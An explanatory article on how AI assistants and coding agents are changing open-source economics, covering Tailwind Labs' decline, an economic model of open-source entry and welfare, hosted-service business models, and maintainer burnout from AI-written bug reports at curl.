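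Tailwind Labs' figures imply that its revenue per visit fell by two thirds. If prices stayed the same, either a smaller share of visits ended in a sale or buyers switched to cheaper licences. Unless automated visits distort the count, the company had a problem with demand, or at least with the kind of visitor it still attracted. In September, one participant on Hacker News argued that the lost audience was the simpler explanation, because the company had never reported a fall in the share of visits ending in a sale, but a smaller audience alone would not explain the drop in revenue per visit.

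Subscriptions would have protected the company better if it had lost its audience than if its customers had found a substitute, since existing subscribers don't need to discover the product again. Walling thought an annual fee would have made the decline much slower, and Joost argues that existing subscribers would have kept the company going when traffic fell. Wathan replied that customers could have downloaded everything and cancelled, that fewer would have bought in the first place, and that those who switched to AI would have cancelled anyway. But he conceded that annual fees for teams might have made a substantial difference, because businesses mind them less and need to give new employees access.

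Tailwind Labs itself tried to address demand with a new product, ui.sh, which was meant to help customers' AI tools produce better designs. Wathan planned to charge a subscription for it. One buyer said on Hacker News that it was excellent in April but that the models had since improved enough to do the same work without it. If other customers had the same experience, the new product was losing its value for much the same reason as the old one. The company closed ui.sh to new customers when it joined Shopify.

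The most useful evidence would be the number of sales per first-time human visitor. If it stayed stable, that would suggest the company had lost its audience, whereas a decline would suggest that demand had fallen among the people who still visited. This figure would not show what Tailwind Labs would have earned without AI, because there is no similar company unaffected by AI to compare it with. Tom Wilkie, chief technology officer of the software company Grafana Labs, told LeadDev that AI was an excuse for not building a successful business, and noted that many open-source companies failed before AI arrived. One company's history can't rule out his explanation, but it does show that sales of products built around a free framework can collapse while use of the framework is at a record high.

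Tailwind's recovery may be harder to repeat than its decline. Sponsors came forward within two days because so many developers knew the name, and Shopify bought a team whose work it already relied on. The maintainer of a little-known library who announced that the money had run out could not count on the same recognition.

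## Does economic theory predict that open source will shrink?

In January 2026, Koren and colleagues used a mathematical model to try to work out what would happen if open-source projects in general stopped earning anything from visitors, which one company's losses can't show. If developers are rewarded only through direct use, the model predicts that open source will shrink severely and leave users worse off, even though AI makes software easier to use. It predicts much milder effects if developers get much of their income regardless of how people use the software, or if AI makes packages much cheaper to build and maintain.

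All four economists came to the subject from international trade. Learner reports in *Someone else's code* that they began with standard trade models, in which firms make products of differing quality and compete for customers. In their version, developers take the place of firms and compete for attention as well as money.

### How the model works

A developer first decides whether to start a project. Building it costs Φ, and the developer learns how good it is only afterwards. Most projects turn out mediocre and a few excellent. The chance that a project's quality exceeds x, where 1 is the minimum, is x^−γ. If γ is 3, one project in eight is more than twice as good as the minimum, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good.

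Once the project exists, the developer decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, τ, which covers packaging, documentation and maintenance. Each user brings the developer a reward, π, and the developer shares the project if the total reward from its users is at least τ. For example, if sharing cost $1,000 and each user was worth 10 cents, a project would need 10,000 users to be worth sharing. The reward can be money, reputation or a better chance of a job.

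Users first choose a package, and a better package attracts more of them, but never all, because their needs differ. A package's number of users is proportional to q^σ, where q is its quality and σ describes how readily users switch between packages. If σ is 1.5, a package twice as good as another has 2.8 times as many users.

They then use the package either directly or through an AI assistant. If AI-mediated use is ζ times as productive as direct use, the share of users who choose it is

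v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where θ describes how readily users switch between the two. When both are equally productive, half of the users choose each. With θ at 3, an assistant that makes users a third more productive attracts 70% of them.

Developers keep starting projects until the expected reward equals the cost of building. The number of shared packages is then π/(τΛ^σ), where Λ is a constant that depends on γ and σ. With the economists' values, Λ^σ equals 2, so the average shared package earns twice what it costs to share. The surplus covers the cost of building, including for projects that developers never share. The number of projects started does not appear in the formula because extra projects compete for the same users and the weakest drop out.

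Developers also build software out of other software, so a new project costs less when the available packages are more numerous, better or easier to use. The weight of existing software in that process is β, and human labour makes up the rest. If β is 1/3, doubling the value developers get from existing packages reduces the cost of a new project by about 21%.

### Cheaper development against lost reward

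AI assistance has two opposing effects in this system. It makes every package easier to use, which helps users and reduces the cost of building new projects. But in what Koren and colleagues call the traditional business model, only direct users bring in a reward, so if 70% of use is AI-mediated, π falls by 70%.

The lost reward has the larger effect. A 1% fall in reward per user reduces the number of projects by 1.25%, while a 1% gain in ease of use increases it by less than 0.4%. These figures come from the following values.

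| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | Share of use that is AI-mediated | 70% | Chosen as an example |
| θ | How readily users switch between direct and AI-mediated use | 3 | Field experiments with coding assistants |
| σ | How readily users switch between packages | 1.5 | Research on video games and consoles |
| β | Weight of existing software in building new software | 1/3 | Studies of production in technology firms |
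| γ | How rare high quality is | 3 | Distribution of stars on GitHub |

The value of σ has the weakest basis. Nobody has measured how readily users switch between open-source packages, so the economists borrowed a figure from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles.

Suppose developers used to start 1,000 projects and share 100 of them, and AI-mediated use then rises from zero to 70%. Since π falls to 30% of its old level and τ stays the same, the number they share falls to 30.

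The number of projects started, which economists call entry, falls to (1 − v)^1.125 of its old level, or about 26%, so developers start about 260 projects instead of 1,000. Entry falls further than reward because the cost of building a project rises by 16%. The assistant alone would reduce that cost by about 12%, but developers now have far fewer packages to build on.

Average quality falls by only 5%. If developers had still started 1,000 projects, only the best would have survived the lower reward, and average quality would have risen by half. But with fewer projects competing for users, weaker ones can survive. Koren and colleagues write in their introduction that the quality threshold for sharing rises, but by their formulas it is 5% lower once the number of projects started has adjusted.

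User welfare falls to 64% of its original level. In the model, welfare is the product of average quality, ease of use and variety^(1/σ), where variety is the number of shared packages. Lower quality multiplies welfare by 0.95, and the ease of use added by the assistant multiplies it by 1.49. The smaller choice of packages multiplies it by 0.45, which more than cancels the assistant's benefit.

Larger shares of AI-mediated use make the result worse. At a 90% share, entry falls to about 8% of its old level and welfare to 42%, and both approach zero as direct use disappears. The economists therefore conclude that open source under the traditional business model "cannot survive widespread AI adoption". Welfare still falls under their alternative parameter values, to 57% with θ at 4 and to 60% with β at 2/3.

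### How much income must not depend on visits?

AI makes projects easier to build, so developers could accept a slightly lower reward and still start as many as before. Koren and colleagues calculate that the reward per user must stay above (1 − v)^ω times its old level, where v is the share of use mediated by AI and ω is 0.1 with their parameter values. If that share is 70%, the reward could fall by only about 11%.

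To apply this limit to actual income, they divide a developer's old income per user, π₀, into two parts. A share α is usage-independent, such as grants and enterprise contracts, and the remaining 1 − α depends on use. Direct users, who are 1 − v of the total, still contribute their full amount to the second part. AI-mediated users contribute less by a fraction ρ, which is 0 if they contribute as much as direct users and 1 if they contribute nothing. The new income relative to the old is

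π/π₀ = α + (1 − α)[(1 − v) + (1 − ρ)v]

The expression in square brackets simplifies to 1 − ρv, which leaves

π/π₀ = 1 − (1 − α)ρv

For example, a project that used to earn $40,000 in grants and $60,000 from visitors to its documentation would have an α of 0.4. If 70% of its use becomes AI-mediated and brings in nothing, its income from visitors falls to $18,000 and its total income to $58,000, or 58% of the original. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 0.6 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.58.

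For total income to stay above 89% in these conditions, (1 − α) × 0.7 can be no more than about 0.11, so at least 84% of income must be independent of usage. If all income depends on usage, AI-mediated users must each contribute at least 84% as much as direct users. The required share of usage-independent income falls only moderately with adoption, from 87% when half of use is AI-mediated to 77% when nine-tenths is.

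However, the 84% applies to keeping the old number of projects, a much stricter goal than keeping users as well off as before. At that level of income, users would be more than 40% better off, because they would have the assistant and 89% of the old variety. By the same formulas, user welfare falls below its old level only if reward per user drops by more than about 45%. Usage-independent income of about 35% would be enough to prevent that.

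There is still a case for the stricter goal. Koren and colleagues show that developers start too few projects even without AI, because they receive only a tiny share of the value they create. Developing open-source software costs around 0.1% of its value to users, so users could lose more from even a small drop in development than developers save.

### Nobody has measured α

Koren and colleagues judge that enterprise and foundation funding falls well short of 84% of income in many parts of open source, but they don't estimate the share of income that is independent of usage. They cite the $7.7 billion that organisations contribute each year, but converting that into a share would require a comparable total for everything else that rewards developers.

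They also cite the estimate that large enterprises made up 69% of the market for open-source services. That estimate covers commercial services and leaves out unpaid work and reputation, so it doesn't measure α either. But using it for α shows how much the unknown value matters. If α were 69%, reward per user would fall by 22%, the number of projects would fall by about 14%, and users would be roughly 30% better off than before AI.

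A single α would also hide the difference between visible projects and deeply embedded ones. The paper acknowledges that its model treats packages as identical except in quality. But α could be near zero for a framework that sells templates to its readers, and close to one for a compression library whose maintainer works on it during paid hours.

Some developers reject the premise that open source depends on contact with users. The blog post *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* describes this contact as something projects "supposedly rely on for survival". Koren addressed this kind of objection on the podcast Practical AI in April 2026, saying that most open-source developers aren't looking for direct payment but do want recognition, a better job or the satisfaction of solving other people's problems. The model assumes that all these rewards are roughly proportional to the human attention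 a project receives.

Learner's career supports part of that answer. Before becoming a journalist, Learner released a free tool that shows the path of water down a river, and says its popularity led to a job at the Financial Times. An employer might have been less impressed by a million automated downloads. Koren made the same point by asking Learner why a developer who wants to be popular among humans should write something "only used by machines".

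But a broader definition of reward makes α harder to measure and possibly larger. Some people write a package because they need it themselves and publish it because that takes little extra effort, so their reward doesn't depend on whether anyone visits. The model leaves out developers for whom enjoyment or need alone makes sharing worthwhile. They would keep publishing even if π fell to zero, but they might be less willing to answer strangers' bug reports for years, which is part of what τ is supposed to cover.

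### What if AI also reduces the cost of maintenance?

In the model, AI does not change τ, the cost of sharing and maintaining a package. This assumption has a large effect on the result because the number of shared packages is π/(τΛ^σ). If the reward and τ both fell by 70%, the number of packages would not change.

The table applies the model's formulas to several scenarios. All but the last row assume that 70% of use is AI-mediated. Each result is a percentage of the level before AI.

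| Assumption | Projects started | Packages shared | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward falls by 70% | 26 | 30 | 95 | 64 |
| Reward falls by 45% | 55 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward falls by 11% | 100 | 89 | 104 | 144 |
| Reward falls by 70%, sharing cost by 50% | 28 | 60 | 78 | 83 |
| Reward falls by 70%, sharing cost by 70% | 30 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Reward falls by 70%, labour cost of building by 84% | 100 | 30 | 149 | 100 |
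| Only developers use AI, reward unchanged | 116 | 100 | 105 | 105 |

Cheaper maintenance protects users by preserving variety, but it does little to keep up the number of projects started. When the reward and the cost of sharing both fall by 70%, developers start only 30% as many projects as before. They share a much larger proportion of them, including weaker ones, so average quality falls by a third.

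*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* incorrectly states that entry rises when the cost of sharing, τ, rises. In Koren and colleagues' formula, a 1% rise in τ changes entry by (β/γ − β/σ)/(1 − β/γ) percent, which is negative because γ is larger than σ. With their values it is −0.125, so a 10% increase in sharing costs would reduce entry by a little over 1%. The correct sign slightly strengthens the case for cheaper maintenance.

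Koren has since suggested that τ is falling. On Practical AI, Koren listed the chores of publishing a package, such as choosing a licence, uploading the code and writing documentation, and said that AI makes many of them easier, which would probably lead to more packages. On the forum of Plone, an open-source content-management system, a participant discussing Koren and colleagues' work argued similarly that experienced developers have limited time for community projects, and that AI can help them contribute faster and improve the result.

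Maintainers have begun to use the tools. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. The share of code changes that credited an AI tool rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The share made with AI help is probably higher, since many people don't disclose it. But the figures don't measure how much time the tools saved, and writing code is only part of maintenance. Poor AI-generated contributions, which a maintainer has to read and reject, would raise τ.

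Release records don't settle the matter either. According to *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), Python packages created after ChatGPT came out averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages created in 2014. The increase might mean that each release takes less work, but it began in 2019, when the figure reached 10, and tools that automate testing and publishing could explain it just as well.

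### What if agents do most of the building?

The model also treats human labour as a fixed cost. AI makes existing packages easier to use, which reduces the cost of a project by 12% in the example, but it doesn't reduce the price of the remaining work. Koren and colleagues justify this with evidence that experienced developers keep control of design and implementation. That evidence dates from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

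The labour cost of building would have to fall by about 84% to return the number of projects to its pre-AI level. Even then, developers would share only 30% as many packages as before, because the number shared depends on developers' reward and the cost of sharing. The shared packages would be better, though, because developers would choose them from a larger pool, and users would be about as well off as before AI.

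Agents may also write a function themselves instead of importing a package that contains it, a possibility that helped inspire the research. Koren told Practical AI that in late 2025 social media was full of people showing off apps they had made with AI, and that it seemed pointless to download an app anybody could recreate in half an hour. But in the January model, every user still chooses a package, and AI affects only how they use it.

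Adding this kind of substitution would reduce developers' rewards further. If one user in five had an agent write the code from scratch, the 30 packages in the example would fall to 24. The effect on users is less clear, since those who no longer need a package don't suffer when it disappears. Koren thinks AI still needs a continuing supply of open source. SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought* quotes Koren as saying that "you cannot just freeze the current state" and live off it. This is plausible for code that must handle new hardware, new standards or newly discovered faults, but less so for a routine that formats dates.

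The model also leaves out which packages AI agents tend to choose. It assumes that people choose a package on its merits and then decide how to use it, but Batikas found that models similar to Copilot favoured packages that were already popular. If agents do most of the choosing, a good new package could struggle to find users of either kind.

### Why are there more new packages, not fewer?

Counts of new packages have gone up, though a fall in entry to 26% of its old level should be easy to see. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) tracked new packages on PyPI and on the main registries for Rust (crates.io), Ruby (RubyGems) and PHP (Packagist). On PyPI, growth averaged 26% a year before ChatGPT's release and 1% a year from then until January 2025. It recovered to 23% after the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Over the same periods, growth on crates.io went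 from 39% to 19% and then to 123%.

Some of these packages may be spam or abandoned experiments, so Malo and colleagues repeated the analysis for PyPI using only projects with a second release within 90 days, and for crates.io using only projects with more than one version. Growth still sped up significantly on both, as it did on RubyGems and Packagist. But on PyPI the speed-up was only slightly larger than the slowdown that followed ChatGPT's release, so growth roughly returned to its earlier pace. The other three registries grew much faster than they had before ChatGPT.

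The timing doesn't prove that coding agents were responsible. When the researchers moved the assumed starting date by up to six months in either direction, they still found faster growth, but the best-fitting date differed between registries. They also note that spam, changes in registry policy or an influx of new developers could have contributed. Their data on new packages don't include npm, which distributes Tailwind CSS and most other packages for building websites.

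Koren and colleagues' model allows for open source to grow at first. In the short-run version, developers have begun to use AI but users still visit projects directly, so software becomes cheaper to build while the reward per user stays the same. With the values used above, developers start 16% more projects, and average quality and user welfare rise by 5%. Open source shrinks later, when users switch to AI too. The model compares conditions before and after that switch but does not estimate how many years the switch takes.

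This only partly explains the registry counts. The short-run version predicts that developers will start more projects but won't distribute the extra ones, so the number of shared packages will stay the same. Packages on PyPI, however, appear to be shared. New public repositories on GitHub, which rose by 67% in a year according to Malo and colleagues, fit the prediction better because many contain code that nobody else uses.

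The two are compatible if many new packages aren't shared in the model's sense, which includes documenting and maintaining them. A developer can upload an agent's work to a registry in minutes and never return to it. A second release within 90 days is some evidence of care, but far less than years of maintenance. Another possible explanation is that τ has fallen. In that case the number of shared packages would rise even in the short run, and the assumption of a fixed τ would make the long-run forecast too pessimistic.

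If τ has fallen, many of the packages from 2025 and 2026 should still be receiving fixes in 2028 and have users outside the team that made them, but few should if developers are mostly uploading code and leaving it. Malo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring continued use and maintenance. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, they found a median of 4 contributors for newer projects and 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT, but the older projects have had years longer to recruit.

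Even a good survival count would test the central claim only if it separated projects by how they earn their rewards. The model predicts the steepest decline where direct use provides nearly all of the reward and most users have moved to AI. If people kept starting and maintaining such projects, that would be strong evidence against the model. Growth among packages that companies pay their own staff to write would not be strong evidence against it, because those packages have a high α and the model predicts little decline for them.

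## Which ways of earning money fail, and which gain?

Companies that sell products through their documentation can lose customers as more people use software through AI tools, while some hosted services are gaining customers. The difference depends mostly on where the customer pays. A coding agent can read a manual and ignore the template on sale beside it, but it can't create a database on a company's servers unless somebody has an account there.

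| Source of income | What AI-mediated use removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and components | Readers who would discover the product, and some of the need for it | Customers who already know the product and still want it |
| Advertising in documentation | Human page views | The remaining readers |
| Consulting | Public questions that lead to paid work | Old clients, referrals and unusually hard problems |
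| Sponsorship | Publicity for the sponsor | Firms that know they depend on the project |
| Paid extra features | Some of the need, because an agent can write a substitute | Customers who want someone to support the features |
| Hosting | Customers whose agents run the software elsewhere | New accounts that agents open or recommend |
| Enterprise support | Simple queries | Contracts for urgent fixes and guaranteed help |
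| Employers' staff time | Some of the reason to share fixes | The employer's own need for working software |
| Grants | Nothing directly | The same grant, even if use grows |

### Income that depends on readers

Advertising losses are the easiest to calculate. Suppose a documentation site has 100,000 human page views a month and earns $3 per thousand. If 70% of those views move to AI assistants, monthly income falls from $300 to $90, no matter how often the assistants fetch the pages.

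Consulting income will probably fall more slowly, because assistants are best at routine questions, which seldom led to a contract. But new clients may become harder to find now that so few developers ask for help in public.

Template sellers face a worse problem, as Tailwind Labs found, because AI can replace the product as well as the page that advertises it. Companies that sell extra features on top of a free core partly share this problem. In an experiment Bleasel describes, a developer advocate at the database company Neon used AI to rebuild its console (the web pages where customers manage their databases) in about half a day for around $100. The advocate wanted to show that the real product was the service behind the console, which someone still has to run. A company that sells only the console would have less left to sell.

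Employers' contributions of staff time look safer, but AI weakens one of the reasons for making them. *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 IT leaders. Companies that contributed to open source reported returns of up to five times their investment, while those that kept private copies and workarounds spent many hours of labour on them. Employers therefore contribute partly to avoid the work of maintaining private fixes. A company can now have an AI agent make and maintain those fixes in its own copy of a library. If many companies did so, maintainers would lose contributions even if their readership stayed the same.

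### Why agents bring customers to hosted services

Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks a coding agent for a booking website. The agent creates a database at a hosting company to store appointments, on an account that belongs to the owner or to the app-building platform the owner is using. If the site outgrows the free allowance, the hosting company charges for the extra use. The agent also installs a free library from npm to handle dates. The library may run every time a customer makes a booking, but its maintainer doesn't know the salon exists and has no way to bill it.

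Supabase has grown quickly by selling a hosted version of PostgreSQL, an open-source database, with tools for logins and file storage. In April 2025, it raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion (Garfinkle, 2025, *Supabase raises $200 million Series D at $2 billion valuation*). In June 2026, it raised another $500 million at a valuation of $10.5 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Supabase raises $500M as AI coding tools drive 'phenomenal' growth*).

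Supabase (2026) reported in June that database launches, most of them by AI tools, had grown by 600% in a year. It credited Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with speeding up its growth since January by enabling more people to build software.

Revenue is better evidence than investment that agents bring paying customers, because investment reflects what investors expect a company to earn. *Supabase*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualised revenue at $30.4 million at the end of 2024, $101 million a year later and $251 million at the end of October 2026. Supabase's founders also report that users who sign up through agents are more likely to become paying customers. One reason is that the agent finishes the setup, whereas people signing up on their own often give up before they have a working database.

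Many of the new databases, however, bring in little or no revenue. By Sacra's estimates, Supabase grew from about 8 million to 50 million databases in a year, and revenue now averages about $5 per database per year. Revenue grew about two and a half times in the first ten months of 2026, well short of the sixfold growth in databases. Subscriptions start at $25 a month, so a small minority of paying users must support many free experiments. Sacra lists the cost of idle databases among the company's main risks.

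Supabase is trying to reduce that cost. In October, Supabase (2026) announced $150 million of new funding and the purchase of Turso, which has rewritten SQLite, a small open-source database. Copplestone (2026) explains in *Supabase is acquiring Turso* that Turso's system lets one server manage millions of databases by loading each one only when someone needs it.

Tailscale, which sells private networking software to companies, has also gained from agents' recommendations. It had nearly 40,000 paying business customers in July 2026, twice as many as in November, according to BetaKit's *Tailscale catches AI tailwinds as it nears 40,000 paid business customers* (2026). Its chief executive, Avery Pennarun, attributes the growth to word of mouth and demand from AI, including agents that began recommending, buying and deploying Tailscale in large numbers early in the year. He expected many of the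 customers who arrived with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to leave, but so far they have stayed. BetaKit doesn't report how many customers agents brought in, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from them.

Hosting has its own risks. An agent that can set up a hosted database can also install the free version on a rented server, which used to take enough skill and patience that many people preferred to pay for hosting. Bleasel observes that agents often choose the hosted version anyway, since somebody has to keep the software running. App-building platforms are another risk. Lovable includes Supabase's databases in its own product, so the person building an app may never open a Supabase account. Supabase bills Lovable instead, and Lovable could demand a lower price or switch to another supplier.

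A competing host may also win the customer. Vercel's competitor Cloudflare used AI to build vinext, which reproduces the behaviour of Vercel's free framework Next.js. Cloudflare now recommends vinext for running Next.js applications on its own service. Bleasel notes that vinext still depends on Next.js, because Cloudflare's agents track changes to Next.js every day. Vercel therefore pays for improvements that help a competitor sell hosting. Competitors could always copy open-source code, but AI has made it cheaper to build and maintain a separate version.

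### What commercial open-source companies report

Most companies that sell products or services around open-source software say AI is good for them. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* surveyed 225 founders and enterprise leaders. According to the foundation's November press release, 72% "report a net positive impact from AI". Another 8% reported a negative impact, leaving about 20% who reported neither.

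"Impact" covers much more than income from users. According to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), the most common benefit was internal productivity, cited by 73%, followed by market expansion at 46%. Only 39% cited new ways of making money. A company could answer "positive" because its programmers work faster, even if fewer people read its documentation.

The survey also missed companies that had already failed. Suppose AI had driven 75 companies out of business before the survey, leaving the 225 that answered. The 162 positive answers would be 72% of the survivors but only 54% of the original 300. Nobody knows how many companies actually failed, so this example only illustrates how much the result could change.

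Those who answered may also differ from those who didn't. The questionnaire, the Linux Foundation's *2026 COSS Survey* (2026), was voluntary and offered a discount on training courses. It asked how companies "successfully capture economic value at scale", which may have appealed more to leaders with a success to describe. The Foundation produced the report with Serena, a venture-capital firm, and the report's sponsors included Amazon's cloud business and Red Hat, which sells open-source software to enterprises. The survey was not aimed at maintainers who have no company.

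The figures on business models are useful despite these biases. Support and services were the most common source of revenue, at 63% of companies, followed by hosting at 49% and paid features on a free core at 43%. About two thirds combined at least two models. Hosting was more common among larger companies, rising from 35% of those with less than $5 million in annual recurring revenue to 66% of those with more than $20 million. Hosting might help companies grow, or perhaps only larger companies can afford to run it.

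### How much income would a project keep?

Koren and colleagues' formula shows how much a mix of income sources protects a project. In the table, each project earned $100,000 before AI, 70% of its use is now AI-mediated, and its number of users has stayed the same.

| Project | Income that doesn't depend on use | What AI-mediated users contribute | Income now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template seller | $0 | Nothing | $30,000 |
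| Project with mixed income | $50,000 | Nothing | $65,000 |
| Library with salaried maintainers | $95,000 | Nothing | $96,500 |
| Hosted service | $0 | As much as direct users | $100,000 |
| Hosted service that agents favour | $0 | 50% more than direct users | $135,000 |

The template seller keeps 30% of its income, the project with mixed income keeps 65%, and the library keeps about 97%. The last row goes beyond the original model, in which AI-mediated users contribute no more than direct users. Supabase's account of its agent sign-ups suggests that some of these users contribute more, but the low revenue per database suggests that many contribute less.

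More users could make up for some of the losses. The template seller would earn its old income again if it had 3.3 times as many users in the same proportions, assuming the remaining direct users buy as much as before. At Tailwind, revenue collapsed despite a roughly threefold rise in popularity.

### Projects that closed their code

Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling appointments, stopped publishing its production code in April 2026 after five years. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gives one reason, security. AI tools can search public code systematically for flaws, and different tools find different flaws, so the company could no longer be sure which parts were safe. Pumfleet concluded that keeping the code public would put customers' data at growing risk.

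Critics doubted that closing the code would help much. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, accepted that AI can find flaws in public code but noted that Cal.com had already substantially rewritten the parts of its production code that handle logins and data, so attackers studying the public version were working from outdated code. In a thread at Discourse, whose forum software stayed open source, one participant objected that closing the code leaves its existing flaws in place and stops outsiders from helping to fix them.

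Cal.com may have had commercial reasons too. It still publishes a version called Cal.diy under the MIT licence, but without team features, automated workflows or single sign-on, which lets employees use their company login. Businesses are the most likely to pay for those features. Bleasel had long used Cal.com as an example of a cheaper, open alternative to an established product, and considers that kind of company the most exposed to cheap AI-made copies. Pumfleet mentions neither copies nor lost readers in explaining the decision, so Cal.com is weak evidence that answer engines are driving companies to close their code.

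The connection is clearer for Daniel Saidi, who maintains more than 20 projects. In October 2026, *Closing Up* (Saidi, 2026) announced a closed-source replacement for OnboardingKit and plans to make some of the other projects closed-source too. Fewer people were reporting problems, proposing changes or giving feedback, and Saidi disliked providing training data for models that help others build the same thing. The replacement requires a licence key, with a free tier and a cheap paid plan.

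A licence key works somewhat like a hosting account, because an agent needs one to use the software. But the agent can choose a free alternative, including the old OnboardingKit, which remains available under the MIT licence but won't be updated. Saidi expects few sales and hopes mainly for a reason to keep improving the work. In the Linux Foundation's survey, most companies hadn't changed their strategy much in response to AI. Those that had changed their core product were nearly twice as likely to open more of it as to close it.

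### Projects bought by larger firms

A maintainer whose product no longer sells may be able to sell the company instead. Anthropic's purchase of Bun and OpenAI's deal for Astral show that a tool doesn't need revenue to attract a buyer. Infrastructure companies have been buying too. Sacra reports that in July 2026 Vercel announced a deal for Better Auth, which makes login software, and that in August Databricks bought Electric, whose technology puts small databases inside AI agents' workspaces.

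A salaried team does not have to worry about page views and sponsors, but it depends on one employer. A project that receives $20,000 a year from each of ten sponsors would lose a tenth of its income if one left, whereas a single owner paying the full $200,000 could end all of it with one decision. The owner can also move engineers to other work while the project formally continues.

Open-source licences limit the damage. Astral's main tools, the package installer uv and the code checker Ruff, are still open source, and so is Bun. Firerun's *Supabase Buys Turso to Give AI Agents Their Own Databases* (2026) reports a promise that Turso's database will stay open source and that existing customers' databases will keep working. As with Tailwind, others could take over the code if the owner lost interest, but they would have to replace the people who understand it best.

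Ownership by an AI company also creates a conflict of interest, since programmers use Bun and Astral's tools with competing agents. The owner could develop features for its own agent first or respond more slowly to problems that affect rival agents. Competitors can read and copy the code, so they would probably notice crude favouritism, but a team's priorities are harder to monitor. The salary is probably still worth the risk for a project that would otherwise have no paid maintainers, though a project with several steady sources of income has more to lose.

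Few maintainers will get such an offer. Supabase has hired people from the open-source community since its early days. One of them is Steve Chavez, a maintainer of PostgREST, which Supabase uses to connect applications to its databases. According to Contrary Research, Supabase tries to hire developers whose projects have become popular enough. Such jobs therefore also depend partly on visibility.

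### Infrastructure with little to sell

Some critical infrastructure supports a business. A database company, for example, can sell hosting and may gain from agents. The maintainer of a compression library can't sell hosting, because people don't need an account to compress a file.

In *Free, Not Open*, the pseudonymous blogger randogoth (2026) makes a different distinction. On this view, the organisations that depend on Linux, PostgreSQL and the main compilers build them together, while software by one author or one small company has relied on attention for its income. This explains why answer engines threaten Linux less than they threaten a template seller. But the distinction leaves out small libraries that large companies depend on and one volunteer maintains. Their maintainers have neither a paying audience nor employers who share the work.

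The formula gives such a library a small loss mostly because the library never earned much from its users, so a small loss doesn't mean its funding is safe. If its maintainer receives $10,000 a year, 95% of it from a grant, AI-mediated use removes only about $350, but the remaining $9,650 was never enough to live on. A volunteer who earns nothing has no income to lose.

Meanwhile, agents are adding to the demands on these libraries. In a 2026 Open Source Security Foundation survey, also reported by Slashdot, 60% of teams said AI coding assistants had increased the number of external packages in their code. More use can bring a hosting company more accounts and more revenue to pay engineers. But if use of the compression library doubles while its grant stays the same, its maintainer has half as much money per user.

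Some of the money from hosting reaches the software underneath. Supabase listed the development of open-source and PostgreSQL tools among the purposes of its June funding, and it pays maintainers such as Chavez. It has good reason to support components it knows it needs and would struggle to replace. It is much less likely to notice a date library that an agent installed for one customer's website.

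## Are AI tools wearing maintainers out or relieving them?

Burnout is exhaustion from prolonged stress at work, along with growing detachment and a feeling of achieving little. Many maintainers were under strain before coding agents existed. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, about 60% of maintainers were unpaid, and a similar share had quit a project or considered quitting. Maintainers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates Claude Code, so it is only a baseline for judging the effects of coding agents.

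When people get answers from an AI assistant instead of visiting a project's pages, its maintainer may lose sales and thanks, but may also have fewer questions to answer. AI adds work when people use it to write code changes and bug reports, which they then send to the project. This can overwhelm even a project that never earned anything from its documentation.

### Quick to write, slow to review

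On GitHub, outsiders mostly contribute through issues, which report faults or request features, and pull requests, which propose changes to the code. A maintainer reviews each pull request and either merges or rejects it. Writing a plausible pull request used to take hours and some knowledge of the project, which limited how many people sent. An AI agent can now write one in minutes. But *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the maintainer still has to judge whether the code works, fits the project's design, has enough tests and will be easy to maintain.

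Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. Someone with eight free hours can send two changes, which take the maintainer two hours to review. If an AI agent cuts the writing time to ten minutes, the same person can send 48 changes in those eight hours, and the maintainer needs 48 hours to review them, even if most are good.

### What happened at curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks, with many billions of installations. Its security team consists of Daniel Stenberg, who has worked on curl for nearly thirty years, and five others. They receive no pay for the role, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The 2026 curl team*, although a few people in the project sell support for curl. This makes curl an example of critical infrastructure whose income doesn't depend on page views.

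For about six years, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for finding security flaws. In September 2025, the team was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Most reports did not describe a vulnerability.

By then, many of the reports were AI fabrications. In his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one in which the function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. He also mentions the burnout from telling people "This isn't real" many times a day. The share of reports that the team confirmed fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Afroz and colleagues.

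Even then, some AI-assisted reports were valuable. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 13 December 2025, two of that week's six reports were clearly false, but AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce.

curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg said the project had to protect its "survival and intact mental health", in words quoted by *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties*. It also left HackerOne, the website through which it received reports, but returned in March because GitHub had proved a poor substitute, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High-Quality Chaos*.

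The false reports then largely stopped, but the total number of reports kept rising. By late May, curl was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post saying that Stenberg's wife had expressed concern about his working hours. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 16% by April.

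Ending the bounty removed a reason to send junk, but AI models were improving in the same months, so it is unclear which change stopped the false reports. People will clearly send reports in large numbers without expecting payment.

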